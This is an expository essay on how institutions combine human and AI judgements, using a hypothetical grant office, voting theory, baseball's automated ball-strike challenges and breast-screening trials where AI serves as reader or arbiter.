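*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

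The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). A grant decision is this kind of task. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination did better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This may be because people who are good at a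 task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that giving a person the final say will improve on a more accurate machine. They provide little evidence for giving the machine the final say over a person who still takes part, because researchers rarely tested that arrangement.

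Most of the experiments predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), so more capable systems have not yet removed the problem.

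The update revises one earlier finding. In the 2024 analysis, dividing the work between the person and the AI made no statistically significant difference, and only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than either people alone or the better of the person and the AI. This favours specialisation over having the person judge everything again, though Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread studies, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

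Another criticism is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 tasks. Only ten papers included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right.

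When people got such feedback along with explanations of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. They did clearly worse than the better of the two when people got explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

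Feedback is easier to provide in a laboratory than in an office. If the grant office refuses a household, it may never learn whether the roof leaked. For officials to learn when to overrule the system, the office would have to inspect some of the refused homes.

### Letting the machine hand over cases

An institution can give the final say to different parties in different cases. Under a deferral rule, the machine decides the cases it is likely to get right and hands the rest to a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who call this technique "learning to defer".

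For each kind of case, the designer estimates how often the machine and the person would each be right. The case goes to whichever is more likely to be right, with some allowance for the person's time. Low confidence in the machine's answer does not by itself justify a handover, because the person may do even worse on the same cases.

Suppose the grant office's applications divide like this:

| Kind of application | Number | System's errors | Official's errors |
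|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 20 | 40 |
| Unusual | 400 | 180 | 60 |

The official makes 100 errors overall and the system 200, as before. If the system decides the ordinary applications and passes the unusual ones to the official, they make 80 errors between them, fewer than either would make alone, and the official reads 400 files instead of 1,000. The result depends on recognising unusual files in advance, and on the official staying as accurate when every file is difficult. The official never sees the 20 ordinary files that the system gets wrong.

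*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method for deciding which of an AI's answers to release and which to send to experts. The institution sets a limit on the error rate among the released answers, and the method releases as many as it can within that limit. Experts have to evaluate some of the AI's answers to set the cut-off before the method can save them any work, and the paper derives a minimum for the human effort this takes.

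The person can also choose which decisions to hand over to the machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies people who decide whether to act themselves or delegate, and who cannot tell some of the relevant cases apart. It finds that designing the best machine for such a person is fundamentally hard, even in a simple setting.

Any cut-off can become outdated as the machine or the applications change. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting the AI's authority as evidence about the AI accumulates. An office that does this needs a record of who may change the cut-off and when.

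### When the person decides first and the machine last

In most of these arrangements, the machine advises and a person decides. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting its Automated Ball-Strike System overrule umpires. The umpire first judges whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area in which it counts against a batter who doesn't swing. The batter, catcher or pitcher may challenge the call, and the system's measurement is then final.

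Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) says a challenge takes at most about 15 seconds. Greater accuracy was evidently not the league's only aim. It could have let the system make every call, but it says tests in the minor leagues showed that fans, players and managers clearly preferred challenges.

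KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and that the automated ball-strike system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54% of those challenged. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers have the best view of the pitch, so the right to appeal is most useful to the players with the best private information.

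Players challenge only calls they doubt, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate. It also depends on how freely they challenge. They won about 61% of challenges early in a game, when wasting one could hurt them later, but only 40% in the ninth inning, usually the last, when they had less reason to save one. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that in the postseason, teams challenged more often and batters won more of their challenges than before.

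In practice, the umpire keeps most of the authority. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reports that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls three weeks into the season. About 54% of those calls were overturned, so the umpire's call stood more than 98% of the time. Once a team has lost two challenges, it has to accept even an obvious mistake.

The prospect of correction may make umpires more careful. Dave Roberts, manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, told an interviewer that umpiring was improving because nobody wants to be embarrassed. This is one manager's impression, but it fits a distinction that Aghion and Tirole draw. In their model, a superior who investigates more discourages a subordinate from searching for a good project. If everyone already knows what counts as a mistake, however, more checking makes the subordinate behave better. Calling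 balls and strikes is much closer to the second situation.

Baseball's video reviews of other calls, such as whether a runner is safe, give the first decision more weight. Of 1,294 team challenges in 2026, 28% left the call in place because there was no clear and convincing evidence either way. The ball-strike system doesn't favour the umpire's call in this way and can overturn one that was wrong by less than a tenth of an inch. Any institution that allows appeals has to choose between these standards, and a strong presumption in favour of the first decision gives the person or system that made it more authority.

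The grant office could use the same order for narrow questions with measurable answers, such as whether an applicant's income is below the limit. The official would decide first, the applicant could challenge the arithmetic, and the system's calculation would be final. Whether a household deserves help is harder to measure, and an applicant sees much less of the decision than a catcher sees of a pitch. If the calculation determined a refusal, EU law would probably still require that a person be able to intervene.

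## Combining two verdicts into one decision

If an official and a system both judge the whole application and neither has the final say, the office needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. When the verdicts are yes or no, it has only four rules to choose from.

### Why there are only four rules

Two yes-or-no verdicts form four possible pairs. A rule assigns a grant or a refusal to each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Most are absurd, such as those that refuse every household both parties approve. If the office requires only that the rule follow the two parties when they agree, two of the pairs are settled and each kind of disagreement can still go either way, which leaves four rules.

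| Rule | Official says yes, system says no | Official says no, system says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Either may approve | Grant | Grant |
| The official prevails | Grant | Refuse |
| The system prevails | Refuse | Grant |

Giving either the official or the system a casting vote has the same effect as letting that one decide alone, so it does not add a fifth rule. With two voters, every disagreement is a tie, so if the official has the casting vote, the office issues exactly the grants and refusals that the official would have issued alone.

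Under majority rule, unequal weights give the whole decision to the party with the larger weight. If the official's vote counts for 51% and the system's for 49%, the official alone decides, just as with a split of 99 to 1. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the share of the vote that a grant needs. If the official has 60% and the system 40%, either yes is enough when a grant needs 30%, only the official's yes counts when it needs 50%, and both must approve when it needs 70%.

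A rule that leaves disagreements undecided also becomes one of the four rules once the fallback takes effect. If disputed applications lapse, a grant requires approval from both parties, and if they are granted by default, approval from either is enough. The office can go beyond the four rules only by using something other than the two verdicts, such as a coin toss, a third person or a measure of how sure each party is.

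When a person and an automated system each give a yes-or-no verdict, any deterministic rule that follows them when they agree must favour either an outcome or a party when they disagree. "Both must approve" and "either may approve" treat the person and the system alike, but the first favours refusal, because a single no blocks a grant, and the second favours granting, because a single yes is enough. The other two rules, always following the person and always following the system, treat grants and refusals alike but favour one party.

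### The four rules in the grant office

Of the grant office's 1,000 applications, 400 deserve a grant. The official and the system both approve 288 of these and 12 of the other 600. If both must approve, the office refuses 112 deserving households and pays 12 undeserving ones. The table shows the errors under all four rules. The last two columns each show the total with one kind of error counted five times.

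| Rule | Deserving refused | Undeserving paid | Total errors | Cost if wrongful payments count five times | Cost if wrongful refusals count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official prevails | 40 | 60 | 100 | 340 | 260 |
| The system prevails | 80 | 120 | 200 | 680 | 520 |
| Both must approve | 112 | 12 | 124 | 172 | 572 |
| Either may approve | 8 | 168 | 176 | 848 | 208 |

Neither joint rule makes fewer errors than the official alone. But each does the least total harm of the four options when the errors it prevents are five times as harmful as the others.

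Compared with letting the official decide alone, requiring both approvals avoids 48 wrongful payments but adds 72 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful payment is more than 72/48 = 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Accepting either approval avoids 32 wrongful refusals but adds 108 wrongful payments, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If neither condition holds, the official should prevail whenever the two disagree. The system should never have that authority in this office, because it makes more mistakes of both kinds than the official.

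Someone still has to judge how bad it is to leave a family with a leaking roof compared with paying for a repair that did not qualify. This is a policy judgment that cannot be determined from the error rates.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) developed the general theory of the two joint rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a discussion paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 1986. They compared two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher one, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently and a project that one rejects can go to the other, so either approval is enough.

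If each evaluator approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), the probability that the two evaluators disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

A polyarchy and a hierarchy make different decisions only when a project gets mixed reviews. The polyarchy accepts the project and the hierarchy rejects it, so the polyarchy is better if such projects make a profit on average and worse if they make a loss. When good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy earns more if an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

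Sah and Stiglitz assume that the two evaluators are equally good, so it makes no difference which of them said yes. It does matter in the grant office, where 72 of the 120 applications that only the official approves deserve a grant (60%), compared with 32 of the 140 that only the system approves (23%). The office can sensibly grant the first group and refuse the second, which is what happens when the official's verdict prevails.

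The calculation so far also assumes that people judge the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz then let evaluators set their own standards, and found that those in a polyarchy are stricter, because nobody will recheck what they accept and some of the projects they receive have already been rejected elsewhere. A worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy when standards are fixed, but letting evaluators adjust them can reverse this. In one such example, with equal stakes, the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad.

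An official who learns that the system must also approve each grant may start approving doubtful cases. The office should measure the official's error rates again after changing the rule.

### Letting the machine approve but not refuse

A rule that lets either the person or the machine approve has the same outcomes as a rule that lets the machine approve but only a person refuse. Sah and Stiglitz state more generally that accepting a project on any one approval is equivalent to rejecting it only if every evaluator vetoes it.

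In the grant office, 8 deserving households would get nothing and 168 undeserving ones would be paid, as under "either may approve". But the official would read only the 560 files that the system does not approve, instead of all 1,000.

The opposite arrangement, in which the system may refuse but only a person may approve, has the same outcomes as "both must approve", but the official reads only the 440 files the system did not refuse.

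Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost. Compared with having an official read every file and make the final decision, letting the machine refuse applications on its own saves 560 readings and adds 24 errors, while letting it approve them on its own saves 440 readings and adds 76 errors. Letting the machine refuse looks better on these figures, but it would turn away 80 deserving families without anyone reading their files, and the law may not allow that.

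If the machine may approve but not refuse, the mistakes that no person reviews are 120 wrongful payments. A household paid by mistake has little reason to complain, so the office would have to check a sample of automatic approvals to find these payments.

Nowak's proposal for humanitarian aid does not let the machine approve or reject anyone. The machine suggests an aid package for each household in its queue, and a person makes the decision, which formally prevails over the machine's suggestion.

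If a limited budget leaves staff with time and money only for the households that an automated planner selects, a household needs both a place in the plan and a person's approval, so the rule in practice is "both must approve". Nowak simulated aid plans for four household surveys, with enough money to cover a quarter of the households' combined shortfall over three months. The planner left out between 23% and 78% of the households that ranked worst on a food-security scale, because it maximises the predicted improvement per dollar. Among households with equal need scores, it also favoured smaller ones.

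### When both make the same mistakes

So far the official and the system have made their errors independently, and they wrongly approve the same 2% of undeserving applications, or 12 of 600. Now suppose this overlap rises to 5%, perhaps because both rely on the same inflated estimate from a builder, while their individual error rates stay the same. If both must approve, the office pays 30 undeserving households instead of 12.

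The overlap reduces some other errors. The official's 60 wrongful approvals and the system's 120 now have 30 files in common, so "either may approve" pays 150 undeserving households rather than 168. Suppose their wrongful refusals also overlap, on 5% of deserving households. "Either may approve" then refuses 20 of these households instead of 8, and "both must approve" refuses 100 instead of 112. Overlap therefore makes "either may approve" less effective at preventing wrongful refusals and "both must approve" less effective at preventing wrongful approvals, which are the errors an office would choose each rule to prevent.

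Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that when agents have equal error rates, correlation between their errors raises wrongful approvals if all must approve and reduces the number of good cases saved from rejection if any one may approve.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two parties' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. In the grant office, an overlap of 5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. The table uses the cost ratio that suits each rule.

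| Correlation | Applications both get wrong | "Both must approve", wrongful payments count five times | "Either may approve", wrongful refusals count five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 172 | 208 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.41 | 69 | 300 | 277 |
| The official alone, for comparison | – | 340 | 260 |

The correlation of 0.41 comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked 416 people to judge material such as factual claims and AI agents' plans, and compared the majority answers of groups of three with those of AI models. At this correlation, paying a grant whenever either the official or the system approves it is worse for the grant office than leaving the decision to the official, even if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment.

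Correlation varies with the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on detecting synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual AI models across 999 images. Correlations between models were much higher in both studies, at 0.66 to 0.84 for the images and 0.60 for the two models Shi and colleagues compared. Pairing a model with a person therefore usually adds more than pairing it with a second model, and may also add more than pairing two people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and forecasting. In five of them, two people's decisions were more closely related than a person's and a machine's.

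This advantage may shrink if the person sees the machine's answer first. Without help, the groups in Shi and colleagues' study were right on 36.7% of the items that one model got wrong. When people could see that model's three best candidate answers, with reasons, they were right on only 20.6% of those items. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better where the model was right. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop. The study did not establish that the help caused the drop, but the pattern is a good reason to record the official's verdict before showing them the score. Shi and colleagues also suggest this, though they did not test it.

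An official who reads only the files the system has refused knows the system's verdict on every one. The office could mix in some approved files without marking them. This would keep the official's judgement more independent and also provide the sample of automatic approvals that the office needs to check.

Agreement between parties whose errors are correlated is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the official and the system err independently, 12 of the 300 applications that both approve are undeserving, or 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, 30 of the 330 that both approve are undeserving, or 9%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a person who overlooks this correlation and counts the overlapping evidence twice. Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one party tends to be right where the other is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under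 Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision maker can then use the AI's predictions in ways that guarantee an improvement.

An office that has not measured the correlation between errors can still get much of the benefit by choosing a rule based on how serious each type of error is. Li and Hai tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the number of required approvals by the seriousness of each type of error, and assuming the models erred independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlation reduced it slightly further, to 50.77. These were committees of models, so the proportions may differ for a person and a machine.

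### Combining scores instead of votes

A vote leaves out how strong the evidence is. The system may have scored one household just above the pass mark and another far above it, and both count as a yes. Suppose its scores fall into four bands:

| System's score | Share of deserving households | Share of undeserving households |
|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 50% | 2% |
| Weak yes | 30% | 18% |
| Weak no | 18% | 30% |
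| Clear no | 2% | 50% |

The system still approves 80% of the deserving and 20% of the undeserving. We again assume that it and the official err independently. When the official refuses and the system scores a clear yes, about 20 applications are deserving and 11 are not, so the office should grant them. When the official approves and the system scores a clear no, about 7 are deserving and 30 are not, so the office should refuse them. In all other disputes, the official is more likely to be right.

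If the system's verdict prevails only when its score is clear, the office refuses about 27 deserving households and pays about 41 undeserving ones. That is 68 errors, compared with 100 when the official decides alone, with fewer errors of each kind.

Scores improve on votes here because some scores are strong enough to outweigh the official's verdict. Deserving households are four times as likely as undeserving ones to get a yes from the system, and nine times as likely to get a yes from the official. But they are 25 times as likely to get a clear yes from the system. Without scores that strong, the official would be the better guide whenever the two disagreed, and knowing the scores would not reduce the total number of errors.

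The office can get part of this benefit with an ordinary vote by moving the system's pass mark. If the system rejects only clear failures and both must approve, there are about 47 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful payments, and the total of 77 is again lower than the official's 100. The best pass mark for a system that decides alone may therefore be wrong for one that shares the decision. Berger and colleagues studied a design in which a second person settles disagreements between the machine and the first person, and found that moving the machine's pass mark gave a range of trade-offs between the two kinds of error. Requiring two people to both approve, or letting either one approve, gave only one trade-off each.

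Real confidence scores often separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the invented scores do. In Shi and colleagues' study, the model alone was 65.3% accurate, and picking the correct answer whenever the people or the model had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried to achieve this gain with rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by comparing the confidence of the people and the model. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairings, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

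Adjusting the scores so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time does not necessarily solve this problem. A system that is right on 80% of all cases could meet that standard by reporting 80% every time, and its scores would not help decide when to follow the system over the official. Before replacing votes with scores, the grant office should use applications with known outcomes to check whether the system's clear scores are right more often than its weak ones, especially where the official disagreed.

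## Resolving a deadlock between two equal votes

If the official and the system each have one vote under majority rule, they decide 740 of the grant office's 1,000 applications and deadlock on the other 260. Each of the four rules for combining two verdicts would settle those cases by favouring one party or one outcome. A designer who wants to avoid favouring either a party or an outcome has to accept another drawback, such as chance, delay or the cost of a third opinion.

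### Why equality cannot settle a tie

A perfectly even-handed rule would have three properties. It would treat the voters alike, so exchanging the official's verdict with the system's would never change the outcome. It would treat the options alike, so turning every yes into a no and every no into a yes would always reverse the outcome. And it would always decide. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives a short proof that no deterministic rule for two voters and two options has all three properties. In the grant office, the proof takes three lines:

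1. Suppose the official votes yes, the system votes no, and the rule awards the grant.
2. If the two exchange verdicts, the official votes no and the system yes, and a rule that treats the voters alike must still award the grant.
3. Reversing both verdicts in line 1 also gives a no from the official and a yes from the system, but a rule that treats the options alike must now refuse the grant, which contradicts line 2.

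If the rule refuses the grant in line 1, the same steps lead to the opposite contradiction. The proof does not depend on who the voters are or how often they are right, so a more accurate system would not help.

May's 1952 theorem explains why majority voting is still the natural starting point for equals. With two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds in the expected direction when somebody changes their vote. But the theorem allows ties. The proof sketch in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) shows that a rule that treats voters and options alike must declare a tie whenever both options have equal support. Majority voting is guaranteed to produce a winner only if the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains.

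Moulin found in 1983 that when n voters each rank m options, a rule with all three properties exists unless m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) includes a proof. With two options, the only such sum is 2, so a rule exists if and only if the number of voters is odd. With two voters, the only such divisor is 2, so a rule exists for three or five options but not for two, four or six.

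Adding a third option can break the deadlock but produce a worse result. Suppose the office adds a half grant. The official ranks the full grant first, then refusal, then the half grant. The system ranks refusal first, then the full grant, then the half grant. Exchanging "full grant" and "refusal" in both rankings gives each voter the other's ranking, so a rule that treats both voters equally and all options equally cannot choose either of them. It has to award the half grant, which both voters rank last.

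Ruling out such results requires a stricter condition, which *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) also credits to Moulin. The number of voters (n) must share no factor greater than 1 with any whole number from 2 up to the number of options (m), or gcd(n, m!) = 1. Two voters can never meet this condition, however many options they have. A half grant may still be a good compromise when both parties rank it second, but adding it as an option does not guarantee a sensible decision.

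Xia shows that, in many common kinds of vote, a designer can limit unequal treatment to the cases where equal treatment is impossible. In the grant office, the two votes can therefore count equally on 740 files, and the office needs a remedy only for the other 260.

### What each remedy costs

The table shows what each remedy gives up or adds, and the errors that remain across all 1,000 applications. Every remedy that acts only on ties leaves uncorrected the 20 errors that the official and the system both make.

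| Remedy | What it gives up or adds | Total errors | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to refusal | Treats the options unequally | 124 | None |
| Fallback to a grant | Treats the options unequally | 176 | None |
| Casting vote for the official | Treats the voters unequally | 100 | None |
| Casting vote for the system | Treats the voters unequally | 200 | None |
| Coin toss | Adds chance | 150 on average | None |
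| Arbiter who is right 95% of the time | Adds a third judgement | 33 | 260 |
| Deadline with escalation | Adds time and a higher authority | Depends on who decides at the end | Up to 260 |
| Further evidence | Adds information, but may not decide | Depends on what it reveals | Up to 260 |
| Separation | Ends the shared vote | 80 in the earlier deferral example | None |

A fallback takes little effort and always produces a result, but the party that prefers it has no reason to compromise, because it can get the fallback by continuing to disagree. Giving the official a casting vote leads to fewer errors, but it turns the system's vote into advice. Alternating the casting vote from file to file would look fairer and leave about 150 errors if the files arrived in no particular order. It would also let whoever orders the files influence which families get a grant.

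A coin toss settles half of the 260 ties wrongly on average, which adds 130 errors to the 20 shared ones. The total of 150 is halfway between the totals for the two casting votes, and also halfway between those for the two fallbacks, so a coin toss never beats the better option in either pair. Refused families could also reasonably ask why a coin counted for more than an official who wanted to help them. A lottery makes more sense when the office has money for ten more repairs and twenty households have equally strong claims, since no further judgement can separate those households.

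An arbiter who is right on 95% of the disputed files makes 13 mistakes, bringing the total to 33 errors. This matches a majority vote among three judges, but the third judge reads only the 260 disputed files instead of all 1,000. Compared with giving the official the casting vote, the arbiter prevents 67 errors, or about one for every four files read. The benefit depends on the arbiter's accuracy on disputed files, which may be harder than average. The official is right on 180 of the 260, or 69%, so an arbiter who does no better adds work and delay without reducing errors.

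The office can save some of this work by choosing which ties to send to the arbiter. Following the official causes 48 errors in the 120 files that only the official approves, and 32 errors in the 140 files that only the system approves. If the arbiter reads just the first group and the office follows the official on the rest, the total is 58 errors. Sending the arbiter the second group instead takes more work and leaves 75 errors.

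With a deadline and escalation, the official and the system have until a set date to agree, after which a disputed file goes to someone more senior. The waiting time helps only if somebody uses it, for example to correct a wrong income figure. Escalation also has to end with one person, an odd-numbered panel or a fallback, since otherwise the more senior level can tie too. If the head of the office spends half an hour on each file, 260 files take 130 hours. A busy head may start signing whatever the official recommends, which in effect gives the official the casting vote, after a delay.

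Further evidence can improve the decision itself. An inspector might visit the house, or the applicant might send a missing payslip. But the evidence breaks the tie only if it changes one party's verdict, and a fixed formula returns the same verdict until somebody enters new information. If the evidence settles 200 of the 260 ties, the office needs another way to settle the remaining 60. It also needs a rule for who chooses what to investigate, because a party can influence the result by asking only for evidence that might support its own view.

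Separation removes the shared vote, as in the earlier example where the system decided ordinary applications and the official decided unusual ones. No tie can occur, but the disagreement shifts to which applications are unusual, and somebody still has to decide that.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on arbitration between a person and a machine. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes standard practice in most organised European programmes, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree, a consensus discussion or an arbiter usually determines whether to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers have studied the effects of replacing one reader with AI or adding AI as a third.

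In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI read the mammograms alside two radiologists, who did not see its results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans above a set risk score went to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Of 54,991 women, 5,480 had their scans discussed and 1,348 were recalled for tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

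A follow-up analysis looked at how the discussion treated each combination of readers.

| Who flagged the scan | Share recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

These figures, which AuntMinnie also reports, suggest that the radiologists gave the AI's vote less weight than a colleague's. They were more likely to recall a woman when two radiologists agreed than when the AI and one radiologist did, although cancer was ten times as common among those recalled in the second group. The discussion led to about 10 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 scans that only the AI flagged, compared with about 5 per 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged.

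They may have picked out the AI's clearest cases and correctly rejected the rest, so this does not prove that they dismissed the AI too often. Women they did not recall had no further tests, so the researchers planned to count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, once enough time had passed.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old scans with at least three years of follow-up, so more of the dismissed cases could be checked. The study began with 50,000 women from two London screening centres and kept 45,602 after exclusions. One arm used the original verdicts of two human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's verdict with the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's own rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements,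 while the other arbitrated every recall.

After arbitration, the arm with AI detected 49.2% of cancers and the human arm 48.0%. These rates look low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The arm with AI correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, and the human arm 96.5%. Replacing a reader with AI was therefore no worse by the study's standard, but it did not clearly find more cancers.

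Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers and 34.0% of cancers found at the next screening round. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 8.1%. In the human arm, they fell from 15.4% and 12.8% to 5.9% and 5.5%.

The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases in which it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer, and in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it had recalled a woman without cancer. When they overruled a recall, they were therefore right about 96% of the time. A single accuracy figure can look excellent even when the arbiter discards most of the rare cases the AI was meant to find.

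The arbiters often had good reasons to disagree. Experts had marked the location of 84 of the 93 dismissed cancers. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so it correctly flagged the woman but gave the arbiters misleading evidence. Most of the women also had earlier scans, which the AI did not analyse. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence for each marked area, letting it use earlier scans and telling arbiters how their cases turned out, but their study did not test these changes.

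Arbitration also takes up some of the time the AI saves. Human readings halved for scans the AI could process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time still fell by about 40%, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Estimates that leave out arbitration can be too optimistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing a reader would raise cancer detection by about 18% to 20% before arbitration. Warren and colleagues, however, found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

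AI can also add a check after the usual human readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which AI sent 1,345 extra cases to arbitration. Arbiters recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. The arbiters read about 90% of the cases at least as quickly as a routine scan. In a simulation, a stricter cut-off reduced the flagged cases by a third, to 896, but missed one of the 11 cancers. Deciding whether fewer arbitrations would justify missing that cancer requires medical judgement.

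MASAI, the largest trial, does not give AI an equal vote. In this Swedish trial, AI sorts mammograms by risk, so that most are read by one radiologist and the riskiest by two. It also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

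In the MASAI trial, the group screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group (HealthDay, 2026). This met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the trial was too small to establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. MASAI supports using a machine to decide how much human attention a case gets, but it cannot show how to settle a tie between equal votes, because the AI and the radiologists had different jobs.

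### Companies with two equal owners

Two equal owners of a company face the same voting problem, and often no one inside the company can break the tie. Some owners therefore agree on a buy-sell clause in advance. In one common version, either owner may name a price per share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. An owner who names too low a price risks having to sell at that price, which encourages a fair offer. The clause also favours an owner with more cash, because a poorer one may have to sell even at a low price.

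Without such a clause, the owners may need a court to break the deadlock. Under section 226 of Delaware's company law, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian, an outsider whose powers the court defines. It may do so if shareholders cannot elect new directors, or if a split among directors threatens lasting harm to the business and the shareholders cannot end the split.

The best-known recent case concerns TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 employees. *Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017) gives the Delaware Supreme Court's account. Elizabeth Elting owned half of the shares, and Philip Shawe controlled the other half, including one share in his mother's name. The two founders were also the only directors and ran the company together. They held up each other's proposals on hiring, pay, offices and acquisitions, which the lower court called "mutual hostaging".

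TransPerfect remained profitable, but the deadlock damaged it. Managers blamed the feud for resignations, and major clients expressed concern. The company had made no acquisitions since 2013, although acquisitions had generally accounted for 16.5% to 20% of its yearly revenue. The court held a six-day trial and appointed a custodian to mediate, but the founders could not settle.

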